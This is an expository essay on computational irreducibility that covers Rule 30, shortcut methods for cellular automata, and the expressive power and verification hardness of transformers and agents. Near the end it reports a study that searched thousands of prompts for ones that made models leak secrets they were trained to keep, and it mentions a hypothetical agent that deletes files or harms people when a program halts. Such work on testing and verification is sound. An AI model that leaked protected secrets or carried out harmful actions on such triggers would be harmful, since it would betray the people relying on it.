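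Every one-dimensional automaton has a small shortcut. Two steps of Rule 110 are equivalent to one step of a rule that looks at five cells, so a table with 32 entries can replace two steps with one. Bigger tables skip more steps, but each further step makes the table four times as large. Natal and Al-saadi (2024) showed in *Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* that a well-chosen table cuts the time for n steps from the order of n² to n²/log n, but uses more memory. The gain is modest, but it means that no one-dimensional automaton is irreducible unless the definition allows for small speedups.

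### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram's best-known candidate for irreducibility is Rule 30. At each step, a cell takes the value of its left neighbour, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is a 1. Starting from a single 1, the centre cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and continues with no visible pattern. Its first billion values include 500,025,038 ones.

In October 2019 Wolfram offered three prizes of $10,000 each for answers to questions about this centre column. The first two are whether it ever becomes periodic and whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run. The third, about shortcuts, is whether computing the nth value takes work at least proportional to n. Running the rule directly takes about n² updates.

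Wolfram strongly suspects that the answer is yes. A single faster program would disprove this, but proving it is much harder because it requires ruling out every possible faster program. He notes that almost all known lower bounds on computation time are weak, and are essentially just the time it takes to read the input. For the nth value, the input is n, which has only about log n digits.

A "yes" would not rule out a large shortcut. A method that took n operations would find the billionth value in a billion operations, while direct simulation needs about a billion billion. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026) remarks that any improvement below n² is already of interest.

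All three prizes were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a page from a project working on the periodicity question. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column cannot settle on a single value, but longer repeating patterns remain possible. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and outputs the nth value. Such a machine would be very fast, taking one step per digit. The paper shows that it would need at least 8,191 states, which excludes only small machines of this type.

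### Rules that do have shortcuts

In Rule 90, each cell becomes the sum of its two neighbours, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A single 1 develops like this:

```
step 0          1
step 1        1 0 1
step 2      1 0 0 0 1
step 3    1 0 1 0 1 0 1
step 4  1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
```

Rule 90's rows can be worked out from Pascal's triangle, where each number is the sum of the two above it. The triangle's row for step 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. If we write 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, we get 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, which is every second cell of Rule 90's row. The cells in between are always 0.

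The numbers in Pascal's triangle are the binomial coefficients C(n, k), which count the ways to choose k things out of n. At step n, the cell x places to the right of the centre is therefore 1 exactly when C(n, k) is odd, where k = (n + x)/2. If n + x is odd, the cell is 0.

We don't have to calculate these enormous numbers, because there is a simple test for whether one is odd. C(n, k) is odd exactly when n has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. Take the cell 488 places to the right of the centre at step 1,000. Here k is 744:

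```
n = 1000 = 1111101000
k =  744 = 1011101000
```

Every 1 in the lower number has a 1 above it, so the cell is 1. Two places further right, k is 745, which ends in 1 in binary, while n ends in 0, so that cell is 0. Finding a cell's value this way takes ten digit comparisons instead of hundreds of thousands of updates.

Rules of this additive kind have shortcuts from any starting row. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) works through Rule 102, which adds each cell to its right-hand neighbour. After two steps, each cell is the sum of its own starting value and that of the cell two places to its right, because the cell between them has been added twice and cancels out. The same cancellation happens each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps each cell is the sum of just two starting values, its own and that of the cell 1,024 places to its right. Finding one cell's value by simulating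 every step would take 524,800 updates.

Rule 30 is close to being additive. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the next value is 0 if p + q + r + qr is even and 1 if it is odd. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory. But a rule can have shortcuts without being additive. In Rule 22, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells is 1. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a formula for the pattern that grows from a single 1. To count the 1s at step 1,000, we halve the step number and write 500 in binary as 111110100, which has six 1s, so the row contains 2⁶ = 64. For odd steps, we round down when halving and multiply the final count by three.

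The Game of Life has no such formula, but Hashlife, a method Bill Gosper published in 1984, can run many of its patterns very quickly. It divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two, each made of four smaller squares. A cell can influence only its immediate neighbours in one step, so an 8-by-8 square determines the state of its central 4-by-4 part two steps later. Hashlife computes this once and stores the result. When the same square appears again, at any place or time, the program looks up the answer.

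The program combines results for small squares into results for larger ones, and each doubling of the side doubles the number of steps covered. A stored result for a 1,024-by-1,024 square jumps 256 steps ahead. With a glider gun, the same squares recur, so the program soon has nearly all the results it needs and can skip billions of steps. If a pattern keeps producing new arrangements, most look-ups fail and the stored results just take up memory. A universal rule can therefore have enormous shortcuts for some starting patterns, even if it has none for others.

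### Predicting a summary

We may not need to predict every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a simpler rule could predict a coarse-grained version of an automaton, in which one summary cell replaces each block of cells (*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*).

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a summary that turns each possible block into a single value, such as 0 or 1.
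3. Look for a new rule that acts on the summaries. Applying it once to the summarised row must always give the same result as running the original rule for N steps and then summarising.

If such a rule exists, its predictions of the summary are exact. We can check one example, Rule 146, by hand. It gives a 1 for the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 001, and a 0 for all others. We use blocks of three cells and summarise 111 as 1 and every other block as 0. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. A block of 111 must therefore come from nine 1s three steps earlier, which fill that block and its two neighbours. This means a summary cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 three steps earlier. The summary therefore follows Rule 128, the earlier example of a rule with widening gaps. Rule 146 produces complicated patterns, but we can predict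 exactly how its solid blocks of 1s shrink.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, which have two states and neighbourhoods of three cells. The 240 include Rule 110, which is universal, so universality does not prevent a simple summary. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, although a search using larger blocks might still succeed.

The figure of 240 is less impressive than it sounds, because a coarse-graining can leave out nearly everything of interest. As the search for predecessors showed, the block 01010 can never appear in Rule 110 after the starting row. Suppose we divide each row into blocks of five cells and summarise 01010 as 1 and every other block as 0. After the starting row, every summary cell is 0, so the summary follows Rule 0, which turns every cell into 0. This summary meets all the conditions, but we learn almost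 nothing from it about what Rule 110 does. The same method works for any rule that has a block without a predecessor. Rule 30 has no such blocks, since we can always build a predecessor by working from right to left.

But if we only wanted to avoid 01010, this summary would be enough. It covers infinitely many starting rows and every later step, which nobody could check by running the rows one at a time. Irreducibility is a reason to prefer simulation when we want the details of a particular run, but it doesn't prevent us from proving that something never happens in any run.

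### How exact does a prediction have to be?

In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only if prediction is held to the strictest standards. He objects that Wolfram never makes clear what "as many steps of computation" means, and he examines several ways to define it precisely.

One interpretation of irreducibility is that it is a case of the halting problem, in which case algorithms can still be right about many inputs. Another is that predicting the process is NP-hard. Exact answers then take too long for large inputs, but good approximations may be quick to find, as they often are in route planning.

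Tabatabaei Ghomi spends more time on a definition by Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, based on how the work of computing a process grows with the number of steps. Roughly, a process is irreducible if no algorithm's work grows more slowly than that of simulating it step by step, and every alternative has to compute approximations of the same steps. He illustrates growth rates with bacteria that divide once per generation. Adding the new bacteria one at a time takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions for n generations. Doubling the total each generation takes n operations, and computing 2ⁿ by repeated squaring takes about log n operations.

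Growth rates only determine which method is faster once n is large enough. In his example, a clumsy version of the doubling method does more work than one-by-one addition until n reaches about 10, although its work grows far more slowly. Two methods with the same growth rate can also differ in speed at every size. So even if a process is irreducible by this definition, another method might predict it sooner over any period we care about.

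He argues more broadly that prediction is a matter of degree. Weather forecasters measure their success with the Brier score, which is 0 for a perfect record and 2 for being completely certain and always wrong. If two forecasters are each right about rain on six days out of ten, one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, while one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66, which is worse. Neither score is close to perfect, but nobody would conclude that the weather is unpredictable. Even the best scientific predictions have limited precision and reach only so far into the future, so if "predictable" required perfection, nothing in nature would be predictable.

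This shows that an irreducible system can still be predictable, but it doesn't show that a useful rough prediction always exists. Tabatabaei Ghomi goes too far when he writes that irreducibility disappears in a coarse-grained view however we define it, since Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for Rule 30. Accepting less accurate predictions doesn't help much with Rule 30's centre column either. Guessing is right about half the time, and Wolfram reports that he has found no way to do better with statistical tests or neural networks.

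Some prediction is also possible within what Wolfram calls "pockets of computational reducibility". In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, he writes that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them, and that science mostly works within them. Rule 30 has some near the edges of its pattern. Every diagonal parallel to the right-hand edge repeats, with a period that is a power of two. The cell just inside the edge alternates between 1 and 0, so we know it will be 0 at step one billion. The periods get longer further in, and the 54th diagonal repeats only every 4,194,304 steps. The centre column crosses to a deeper diagonal at every step, so these regularities don't help us predict it.

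Even if a system has pockets of computational reducibility, the question we care about may not fall in one. Wolfram notes that scientists studying nature often can't choose their questions. Finding a pocket may also require running the system for a while first.

In *Ученые математически доказали, что знать будущее нельзя даже без случайностей*, the journalist Antipov (2026) describes a study of an automaton with hundreds of coupled cells, each in one of four states. From a disordered start, the automaton always settles into a still pattern, straight waves or spiral waves, but settling can take tens of thousands of steps. On a 14-by-14 grid, changing a single starting cell changed the type of outcome in about half of the cases tested.

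Researchers ran a million simulations of a cellular automaton and used 850,000 of them to train models, including neural networks, to predict from the starting state whether the final pattern would be still or moving. All the models did about as well as guessing. Reliable signs of the outcome appeared only while the automaton was running. Vortices formed, joined by chains of cells, and some of these chains made loops around the whole grid. If the loops began to disappear, the system was heading for a still pattern or straight waves. Spiral waves could not be reliably predicted until the spiral had almost formed.

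The experiment showed only that these models failed with these representations of the starting state, so there could still be a shortcut that nobody has tried. It therefore doesn't support the article's headline, which announces a mathematical proof that the future is unknowable even without chance. For some outcomes, the researchers could also stop the run early because they could tell from the loops what would happen.

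## Do the undecidability theorems apply to neural networks?

A neural network can run the Game of Life exactly, so the theorem that no algorithm can decide the fate of every Life pattern also applies to that network. Whether something similar holds for language models depends on how people use them, because a model that makes one forward pass can compute much less than one that generates text in a loop or works with an external memory.

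### The Game of Life in four units

For any cell, let s be the number of live neighbours, and let c be 1 if the cell is alive and 0 if it is dead. Let x = 2s + c. A cell will be alive at the next step if it has three live neighbours, which makes x 6 or 7, or if it is alive now and has two, which makes x 5. In every other case x is at most 4 or at least 8. The network therefore has to output 1 if x is 5, 6 or 7, and 0 for any other whole number.

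A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Four of them are enough:

```
next state = ReLU(x - 4) - ReLU(x - 5) - ReLU(x - 7) + ReLU(x - 8)
```

| Cell now | Live neighbours | x | The four terms | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 4 | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| alive | 2 | 5 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| dead | 3 | 6 | 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
| alive | 3 | 7 | 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 | 1 |
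| dead | 4 | 8 | 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 | 0 |
| alive | 8 | 17 | 13 − 12 − 10 + 9 | 0 |

As x increases, the output rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 5, stays at 1 until 7, and falls back to 0 by 8. Beyond 8 the four terms cancel out, so the output stays at 0. x is a weighted sum over a 3-by-3 square of cells, with a weight of 2 for each neighbour and 1 for the centre, and the network uses the same weights at every cell.

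We know what every weight in this network does. But if we apply it repeatedly to an unbounded grid, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will die out. The undecidability comes from the repetition and the unbounded grid, not from obscure weights. We can easily predict the result of applying the network once to a finite pattern.

### One forward pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then update. In a step called attention, each position receives a weighted average of the numbers at other positions. The network computes a score for each weight, and a function called softmax usually turns these scores into weights that are proportional to e raised to the score and add up to 1.

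A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it always ends. We can find out what a model outputs for a given input by running the pass.

A single pass is also weak by the standards of complexity theory. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare transformers with circuits that have a fixed number of layers and polynomially many gates. If the transformer uses a fixed number of bits for each value, such a circuit can reproduce the whole pass with AND, OR and NOT gates. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the circuit also needs gates that output the value most of their inputs have.

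Every problem that such circuits can solve is in NC, the class of problems that can be solved quickly in parallel, while predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. So unless P equals NC, no transformer of this kind can predict Rule 110 in one pass for every number of steps, however many weights it has. This supports Wolfram's remark that a computation is too shallow to be irreducible if the data passes through it only once.

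### A model that generates text in a loop

A model that generates text in a loop can use that text as memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how the length of a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer, affects what it can compute. If the length grows only logarithmically with the input, the model gains almost nothing over a single pass. If it can grow polynomially, one idealised type of transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, including predicting Rule 110. With no limit on the length, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

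Early proofs of this last result assumed hard attention, which gives weight only to the positions with the highest score, whereas softmax gives some weight to every position. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax are universal too. The transformers in the proof simulate counter machines, which have a finite table of rules and a few counters that they can raise, lower and compare with zero. Minsky proved in 1961 that these machines can carry out any computation.

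The transformer outputs a token for every rule the counter machine applies. It can then compute a counter's value by counting tokens in the text so far. Attention is well suited to this because an average with equal weights gives the share of positions that hold a particular token.

For example, suppose a machine has to accept strings with an even number of a's. It starts with the number of a's and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. The transformer writes T for each subtraction and Y to accept. At each step it compares the number of a's with twice the number of T's. If there are more a's it writes T, if the two are equal it writes Y, and otherwise it writes nothing and the string is rejected:

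```
abaaa → abaaaT → abaaaTT → abaaaTTY    four a's, accepted
abaa  → abaaT  → abaaTT                three a's, rejected
```

This works for properties that don't depend on the order of the letters. For arbitrary text, the construction also needs relative positional encodings, which adjust the attention score between two tokens according to their positions. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers with and without these encodings on tasks such as recognising prime numbers in binary, using inputs of up to 100 symbols. Accuracy with the encodings was 100% even on inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, but without them it was below 1% on all inputs longer than 100.

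The proof also assumes that the chain of thought has no maximum length and that the precision of the numbers grows with the logarithm of the length of the text. It further assumes that some units jump straight from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and that the network multiplies its attention scores by log n, where n is the current number of tokens.

Without the multiplication, the scores in a fixed transformer can't exceed a certain bound, so in a text of n tokens no token's weight can be more than some constant divided by n. If the network multiplies the scores by log n, a token whose score was 2 higher than the others gets n² times the weight of each of them, which is more than all the others combined.

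Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, studied transformers without these aids. They proved that if such a transformer has L layers, changing one token in a text of n tokens changes its output scores by at most a constant times (log n)^(L−1)/n. A single token therefore has almost no influence in a very long text, but changing one digit in a calculation can change the answer. So even with unlimited precision, no transformer of this type can do arithmetic on inputs of every length while always scoring the right token above the others by some fixed margin. With fixed precision, it can't do arithmetic on inputs of every length even if no margin is required.

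*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of weights can simulate any Turing machine if its context window is long enough. This seems to contradict Qiao and colleagues' result, but the two theorems are about different idealisations of a transformer. Jiang and colleagues point out that the 2025 proof uses hard attention. Qiao and colleagues assume softmax attention, and position codes that start to repeat in long texts because of rounding.

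When the precision does have to grow, it may not have to grow much. In the constructions of *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time or memory. For a trillion steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 40, and the base-2 logarithm of 40 is a little over 5. The assumption of unlimited text is harder to meet, because every real context window has a maximum length.

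### An agent with external memory

In the third setting, a program calls a model repeatedly and keeps a memory outside the model. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as two transformers, one that decides what to do and one that does it, together with a memory and a few simple tools. With a suitable prompt, one transformer could do both jobs. In each cycle, the agent simulates one step of a Turing machine. The first transformer determines whether the machine has halted. If it hasn't, the second applies the machine's table of rules, and a tool writes the result to the memory.

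The researchers proved that for every Turing machine there is an agent of this kind that simulates it. The agent must have unlimited memory. The transformers' precision depends on the size of the machine's table but not on the length of the input. The same tools work for every machine.

They also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators. Each model either answered in a single call or worked as an agent that carried out one operation at a time. On expressions with 30 operators, the agents' accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher. On short expressions they sometimes did worse, because a mistake in any of their many calls makes the final answer wrong.

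A proof of universality requires a machine to get every step right in runs of any length. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will get thirty steps in a row right only 74% of the time.

### Universality before training

Lewandowski and colleagues dealt with this problem by testing every step that could occur. Their proof for Llama 4 uses a lag system, which is similar to the tag systems in Cook's proof for Rule 110. A lag system reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols at the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. The researchers built one with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules that simulates a small universal Turing machine.

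They then looked for a system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every input, that would make Llama 4 apply these rules. The prompt they found lists all 1,857 rules, and with it the model applied every rule correctly when the software always picked the most probable token. Every step of every computation uses one of these rules, so a finite number of tests was enough to prove the model universal.

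This differs somewhat from ordinary text generation, where the model usually can no longer read the beginning of a text that has outgrown the context window. Here an outside program moves the window along the string from the beginning while new symbols are added to the end, so the arrangement is close to an agent with external memory. The string also has to be able to grow. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols, and the rest add one, which only replaces the one deleted. Without those 14 rules, the system could never use more memory than its input takes up, and whether it halts would be decidable.

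A network with random weights can't follow a written prompt, so for their other proof the researchers trained two more networks, one to translate the 249 symbols into inputs and one to translate the outputs back. They left the random weights unchanged. They tried attention networks, recurrent networks and a third architecture, with 30 random initialisations. Every attempt succeeded once the lists of numbers inside the networks had 64 entries.

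In both cases the program came from outside the model. For Llama 4 it was in the prompt, and for the random networks the researchers built it into the translation by training. The model itself only applied one rule at a time to two symbols.

We can therefore infer very little about what training has produced from the fact that a model is universal. If networks can be universal before they have learned anything, we can't use universality to distinguish a helpful model from a harmful one, or a good model from a useless one. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training doesn't increase what a model can compute, but makes this ability accessible through ordinary language. Developers want to know how a model will respond to the prompts that people actually give it, and two universal models can respond completely differently, just as two computers that can each run any program may have different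 software installed.

### Does the network accept anything at all?

Questions about a single pass can also be undecidable if they cover infinitely many inputs. Similarly, the reversibility of two-dimensional automata is undecidable although it concerns only one step. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) considered transformers that accept or reject their input. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every softmax transformer with two attention layers, whether it accepts at least one input.

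The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find an algorithm that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such algorithm exists. For the equation x² − 3y² = 1, for example, we can build a transformer that accepts an input exactly when the equation holds with x as the number of a's in the input and y as the number of b's. It accepts aab because 4 − 3 = 1. Deciding whether the transformer accepts any input therefore means deciding whether the equation has a solution.

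The transformer has to calculate x² and y², but attention can only take averages, so the transformer takes an average twice. The input aab has four positions, including the end marker.

1. The first attention layer gives every position the share of a's, which is 2/4.
2. ReLU units keep this number at the positions that hold an a and replace it with 0 everywhere else.
3. The second attention layer averages again. Two of the four positions hold 2/4, so the average is 4/16, which is x² divided by the square of the number of positions.

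The same method gives 1/16 for y², and also for the constant 1, because the end marker occurs exactly once. The transformer then computes 4/16 − 3/16 − 1/16 = 0 and accepts. Equations with higher powers don't need more layers, because extra letters can stand for intermediate results. For example, x³ = y becomes the pair z = x² and xz = y. The theorem doesn't hold for transformers with only one attention layer.

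If we change the equation to x² − 3y² = 2, the resulting transformer accepts no inputs, because a square number leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, while 3y² + 2 leaves a remainder of 2. We could never establish this by running the transformer on one input after another, but the remainder argument covers every input.

The theorem assumes that inputs can have any length. The construction works if the transformer's fractions are exact or if their length in bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but fixed precision is not enough. In an input with a million positions, a difference of 1 between the two sides of the equation becomes a difference of one in a trillion, which rounding can erase.

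*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) proves a similar theorem for state space models, an alternative to transformers. These models read their input one token at a time and update a fixed-length list of numbers after each one. The satisfiability problem is to determine whether a given model accepts at least one input.

Alsmann and Lange used Minsky machines, which are counter machines with two counters. It is undecidable whether a given Minsky machine ever reaches its final state. Their state space model doesn't run the machine. Its input is a list of moves that claims to be a record of a complete run, and the model checks whether the record is correct:

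- The first layer adds up all the increases and decreases so far, which gives the current value of each counter.
- The second layer recovers the machine's previous state and checks that each move obeys the rules.
- The third layer adds up the violations. The model accepts if there are none and the record ends in the final state.

Suppose a record raises a counter twice, lowers it once and then lists it as zero. The counter is actually at 1, so the second layer signals a violation. The third layer's total is now above zero and can't go down, so the model will reject the record whatever comes next.

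To recover the previous state, the second layer stores past states in the digits of a number. It divides the stored number by 4 and adds the current bit. The previous bit then contributes 1/4 if it was a 1, and all the earlier bits together contribute less than 1/12, so a threshold between 1/12 and 1/4 reveals the previous bit. ReLU units like those in the Life network can do the comparison.

A correct record exists exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also solve the halting problem for Minsky machines. The record may have to be extremely long, and the precision needed to hold the counters grows with the logarithm of its length. Alsmann and Lange show that satisfiability becomes decidable if either the length or the number of bits has a fixed limit.

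Unlimited input length alone doesn't make such questions undecidable. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) studies transformers in which each position receives information from exactly one other position, so they can't take averages. An algorithm can decide whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs, although the problem is EXPSPACE-complete.

### From a class of networks to a trained model

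These last two undecidability theorems are about classes of networks. In each proof, the weights are chosen to match a given equation or machine. A developer has one particular network, whose weights come from training, and the theorems don't establish whether training ever produces a network like the ones in the proofs. The developer cares whether anyone can prove what this one network will do.

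The theorems do imply that some true statements about individual networks can't be proved in a given formal system. Suppose a formal system proves only true statements about transformers, and that whenever a two-layer transformer accepts nothing, the system can prove it. We could then decide whether a two-layer transformer accepts anything by searching in parallel for an accepted input and for a proof that there is none. Since this problem is undecidable, some two-layer transformers must accept nothing even though the system can't prove it. But the argument doesn't identify these transformers or give us any reason to think that a given trained model is among them.

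Some evidence suggests that individual cases can be easy even if the general problem is undecidable. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) studies C-RASP, a small programming language designed to capture what transformers can express. Its programs count symbols and compare the totals. A program for balanced brackets, for example, checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts a trivial set of strings.

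The team translated these programs into a language that already has good automatic checkers. They then searched for smaller versions of 18 benchmark programs, and for 15 of them found a version that the checker proved equivalent to the original on strings of every length. The checking took 10 to 91 seconds per benchmark. In the other three cases, the procedure reached its 300-second limit, though the search for smaller versions may have contributed as much to this as the checking.

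These programs are only a few lines long, and nobody extracted them from trained transformers, so their success doesn't show that a model with billions of weights will be easy to check. Such a model might be far too complicated to analyse even if every question about it were decidable. The class theorems don't establish whether it is too complicated.

The Llama 4 result is different because it is about one trained model. With the right system prompt and the outside program that moves the window, no algorithm can decide for every starting string whether the computation will halt. But these strings are Turing-machine computations written in a special code. The theorem doesn't imply that anything is undecidable about the model's answers to ordinary questions, just as the universality of Life doesn't make it hard to predict what a block will do.

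Users can still bring undecidable questions into an ordinary conversation. A user might ask an agent to run a program and delete a certain file when the program stops, much as the AI in Alfonseca's proof hurts people if a Turing machine halts. If the agent follows instructions reliably and has unlimited time and memory, no algorithm can predict for every program whether the agent will delete the file, even if we understand all its weights as well as those of the Life network. But if the agent has no permission to delete files, we can predict that the file is safe from it without knowing anything about the program.

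## What obstacle remains when memory and running time are finite?

Every real computer has a fixed amount of memory, so questions about what it will eventually do are decidable. For example, if the agent that deletes a file when a program stops can use only a limited amount of memory, an algorithm can determine for every program whether the agent will delete the file. The remaining obstacle is the amount of computation that algorithm needs, which may be far beyond any computer that people could build.

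### A grid of 100 cells

An automaton on a finite grid must eventually repeat a configuration, and it then cycles forever. A grid of n two-state cells has 2ⁿ configurations, so the first repeat comes within 2ⁿ steps, and we can decide what any pattern will eventually do by running it for that long.

For example, we can take five cells from the first Rule 110 example and join the ends to make a ring:

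```
start    0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 1 1 1 0
step 3   1 1 0 1 0
step 4   1 1 1 1 1
step 5   0 0 0 0 0
```

The pattern dies out at step 5 on the ring, but on the endless row it grows forever because the cell to the left of the leftmost 1 always becomes a 1.

Five cells have only 32 configurations, but 100 cells have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer running a billion steps a second would need 40 trillion years to go through them all, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Most runs would probably repeat much sooner. If we picked each configuration's successor at random, the first repeat would come after about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ steps on average, which would take the same computer 16 days.

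A long run can still be easy to predict, as when a pattern counts down from a large number. But determining whether a given rule and starting configuration on n cells will ever produce a certain cell state is PSPACE-complete. This is strong evidence that no method predicts all finite grids quickly. The problem is in PSPACE because simulating the grid step by step needs little memory, however long it takes. For 100 two-state cells, the simulation stores the current configuration and a count of the steps so far, about 200 bits in total.

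The problem is also hard for PSPACE, because an automaton can simulate a Turing machine that uses only a limited stretch of tape, with one cell for each cell of the tape. Each cell holds a symbol, and one of them also holds the machine's head and internal state. A special cell state appears if and only if the machine outputs "yes". A fast method for predicting every finite grid would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, including all of NP. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

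### Counting prompts

Language models have a similar problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens. If the software always picks the most probable token and stops after a fixed number of tokens, each prompt has one definite response. Whether any of these prompts produces a certain output is therefore decidable, since we could try them all. But a computer that had tried a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁰. Each run is short, but there are far too many to try, whereas in the 100-cell grid a single run could be extremely long.

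Testing every prompt works if the set of prompts is small enough. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) trained two open-weight language models to memorise made-up secrets and refuse to reveal them. They wrote eight versions of each of four parts of a prompt, such as the request and the role it assigns to the model, which gave 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts. They ran every prompt on 48 combinations of a trained model and a secret. In 30 combinations at least one prompt extracted the secret, and in the other 18 none did.

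Those 18 results are conclusive for the 4,096 prompts only if the model runs the same way. Repeating the one-at-a-time check reproduced every output exactly, but when the researchers processed the prompts in groups of eight, the number of leaking cases rose to 31.

### The hardness of checking a ReLU network

If there are too many inputs to test, we can try to prove something about all of them from the weights. For ReLU networks, the usual question is whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given forbidden region. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program that answers such questions, and proved that the problem is NP-complete.

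We can see why it is NP-hard by translating 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", each with three variables or their negations. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. We give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true, and let it add up two kinds of terms:

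- For each clause, a ReLU unit checks whether it is false. For "x or not-y or z" the term is ReLU(y − x − z). When the inputs are 0s and 1s, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
- For each variable x, the network adds x − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

No term can be negative, so the output is 0 exactly when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a network can output 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

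The problem is also in NP. Suppose we know which ReLU units are on for an input that produces a forbidden output. With those settings fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find such an input in polynomial time. The reverse task, certifying that no input produces a forbidden output, is coNP-complete.

The problem can be hard even when a network has few inputs. A network with one hidden layer divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. With three inputs and 1,000 hidden units, there are at most 167 million regions, and a program can check them one by one. With ten inputs, the maximum is about 2.7 × 10²³. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that deciding whether such a network's output is ever positive is hard in a sense designed for problems with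 a small parameter, here the number of inputs. This is strong evidence that any algorithm's running time must involve the network's size raised to a power that grows with the number of inputs.

### The hardness of checking a transformer

Results about transformers depend on the type of attention, the precision of the numbers and the length of the input. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied encoders, which take a whole text and output a single verdict, as a spam filter does. They asked whether a given encoder accepts any input at all. Many verification tasks can be stated as this kind of question. For example, to check that an encoder accepts only texts in which every key is followed by a value, we can ask whether it accepts any text that breaks this rule.

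If the numbers have a fixed precision and the input can have any length, the question is decidable but NEXP-hard. NEXP is like NP, except that the proofs and the time to check them may grow exponentially. It has been proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXP-hard problem, whereas the corresponding statement about NP-hard problems remains unproven. However, the hardness proof assumes that positions may be encoded by any method. For position codes that repeat periodically, which are common in practice, the same work shows only that the problem is no harder than NEXP.

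*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves that the same question, again with no limit on the input's length, is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers in which each position receives information from exactly one other. The proof uses another tiling puzzle, whose board has exponentially many columns. The input lists the tiles row by row, each with its column number in binary. To check that a tile fits, the transformer compares it with the previous tile and with the most recent tile with the same column number, which is its neighbour in the row before.

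A small transformer can describe a very large puzzle. The paper constructs transformers whose size is polynomial in n, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols, a number with 309 digits when n = 10. No context window could hold such an input, so the result does not establish how hard it is to check a model on the prompts people can give it.

Limiting the input length makes the problem easier, but it remains hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange proved that it is NP-complete if we write the limit in unary, with one stroke per token, and NEXP-complete if we write it in binary, because a 20-digit binary number can allow inputs of a million tokens. Both results are for classes that include a certain kind of transformer with hard attention.

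Feng and Stiller limit both the prompt and the output, and ask whether any permitted prompt makes a model produce an output that counts as a leak under a fixed test. Their main results cover any model that runs in polynomial time, not only transformers. If the model always gives the same output for the same prompt, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is NP-complete, and certifying that none exists is coNP-complete. If the model picks tokens at random, certifying that the chance of a leak never exceeds one half appears to be harder, because even for a single prompt we would have to count how many of the possible random choices lead to a leak.

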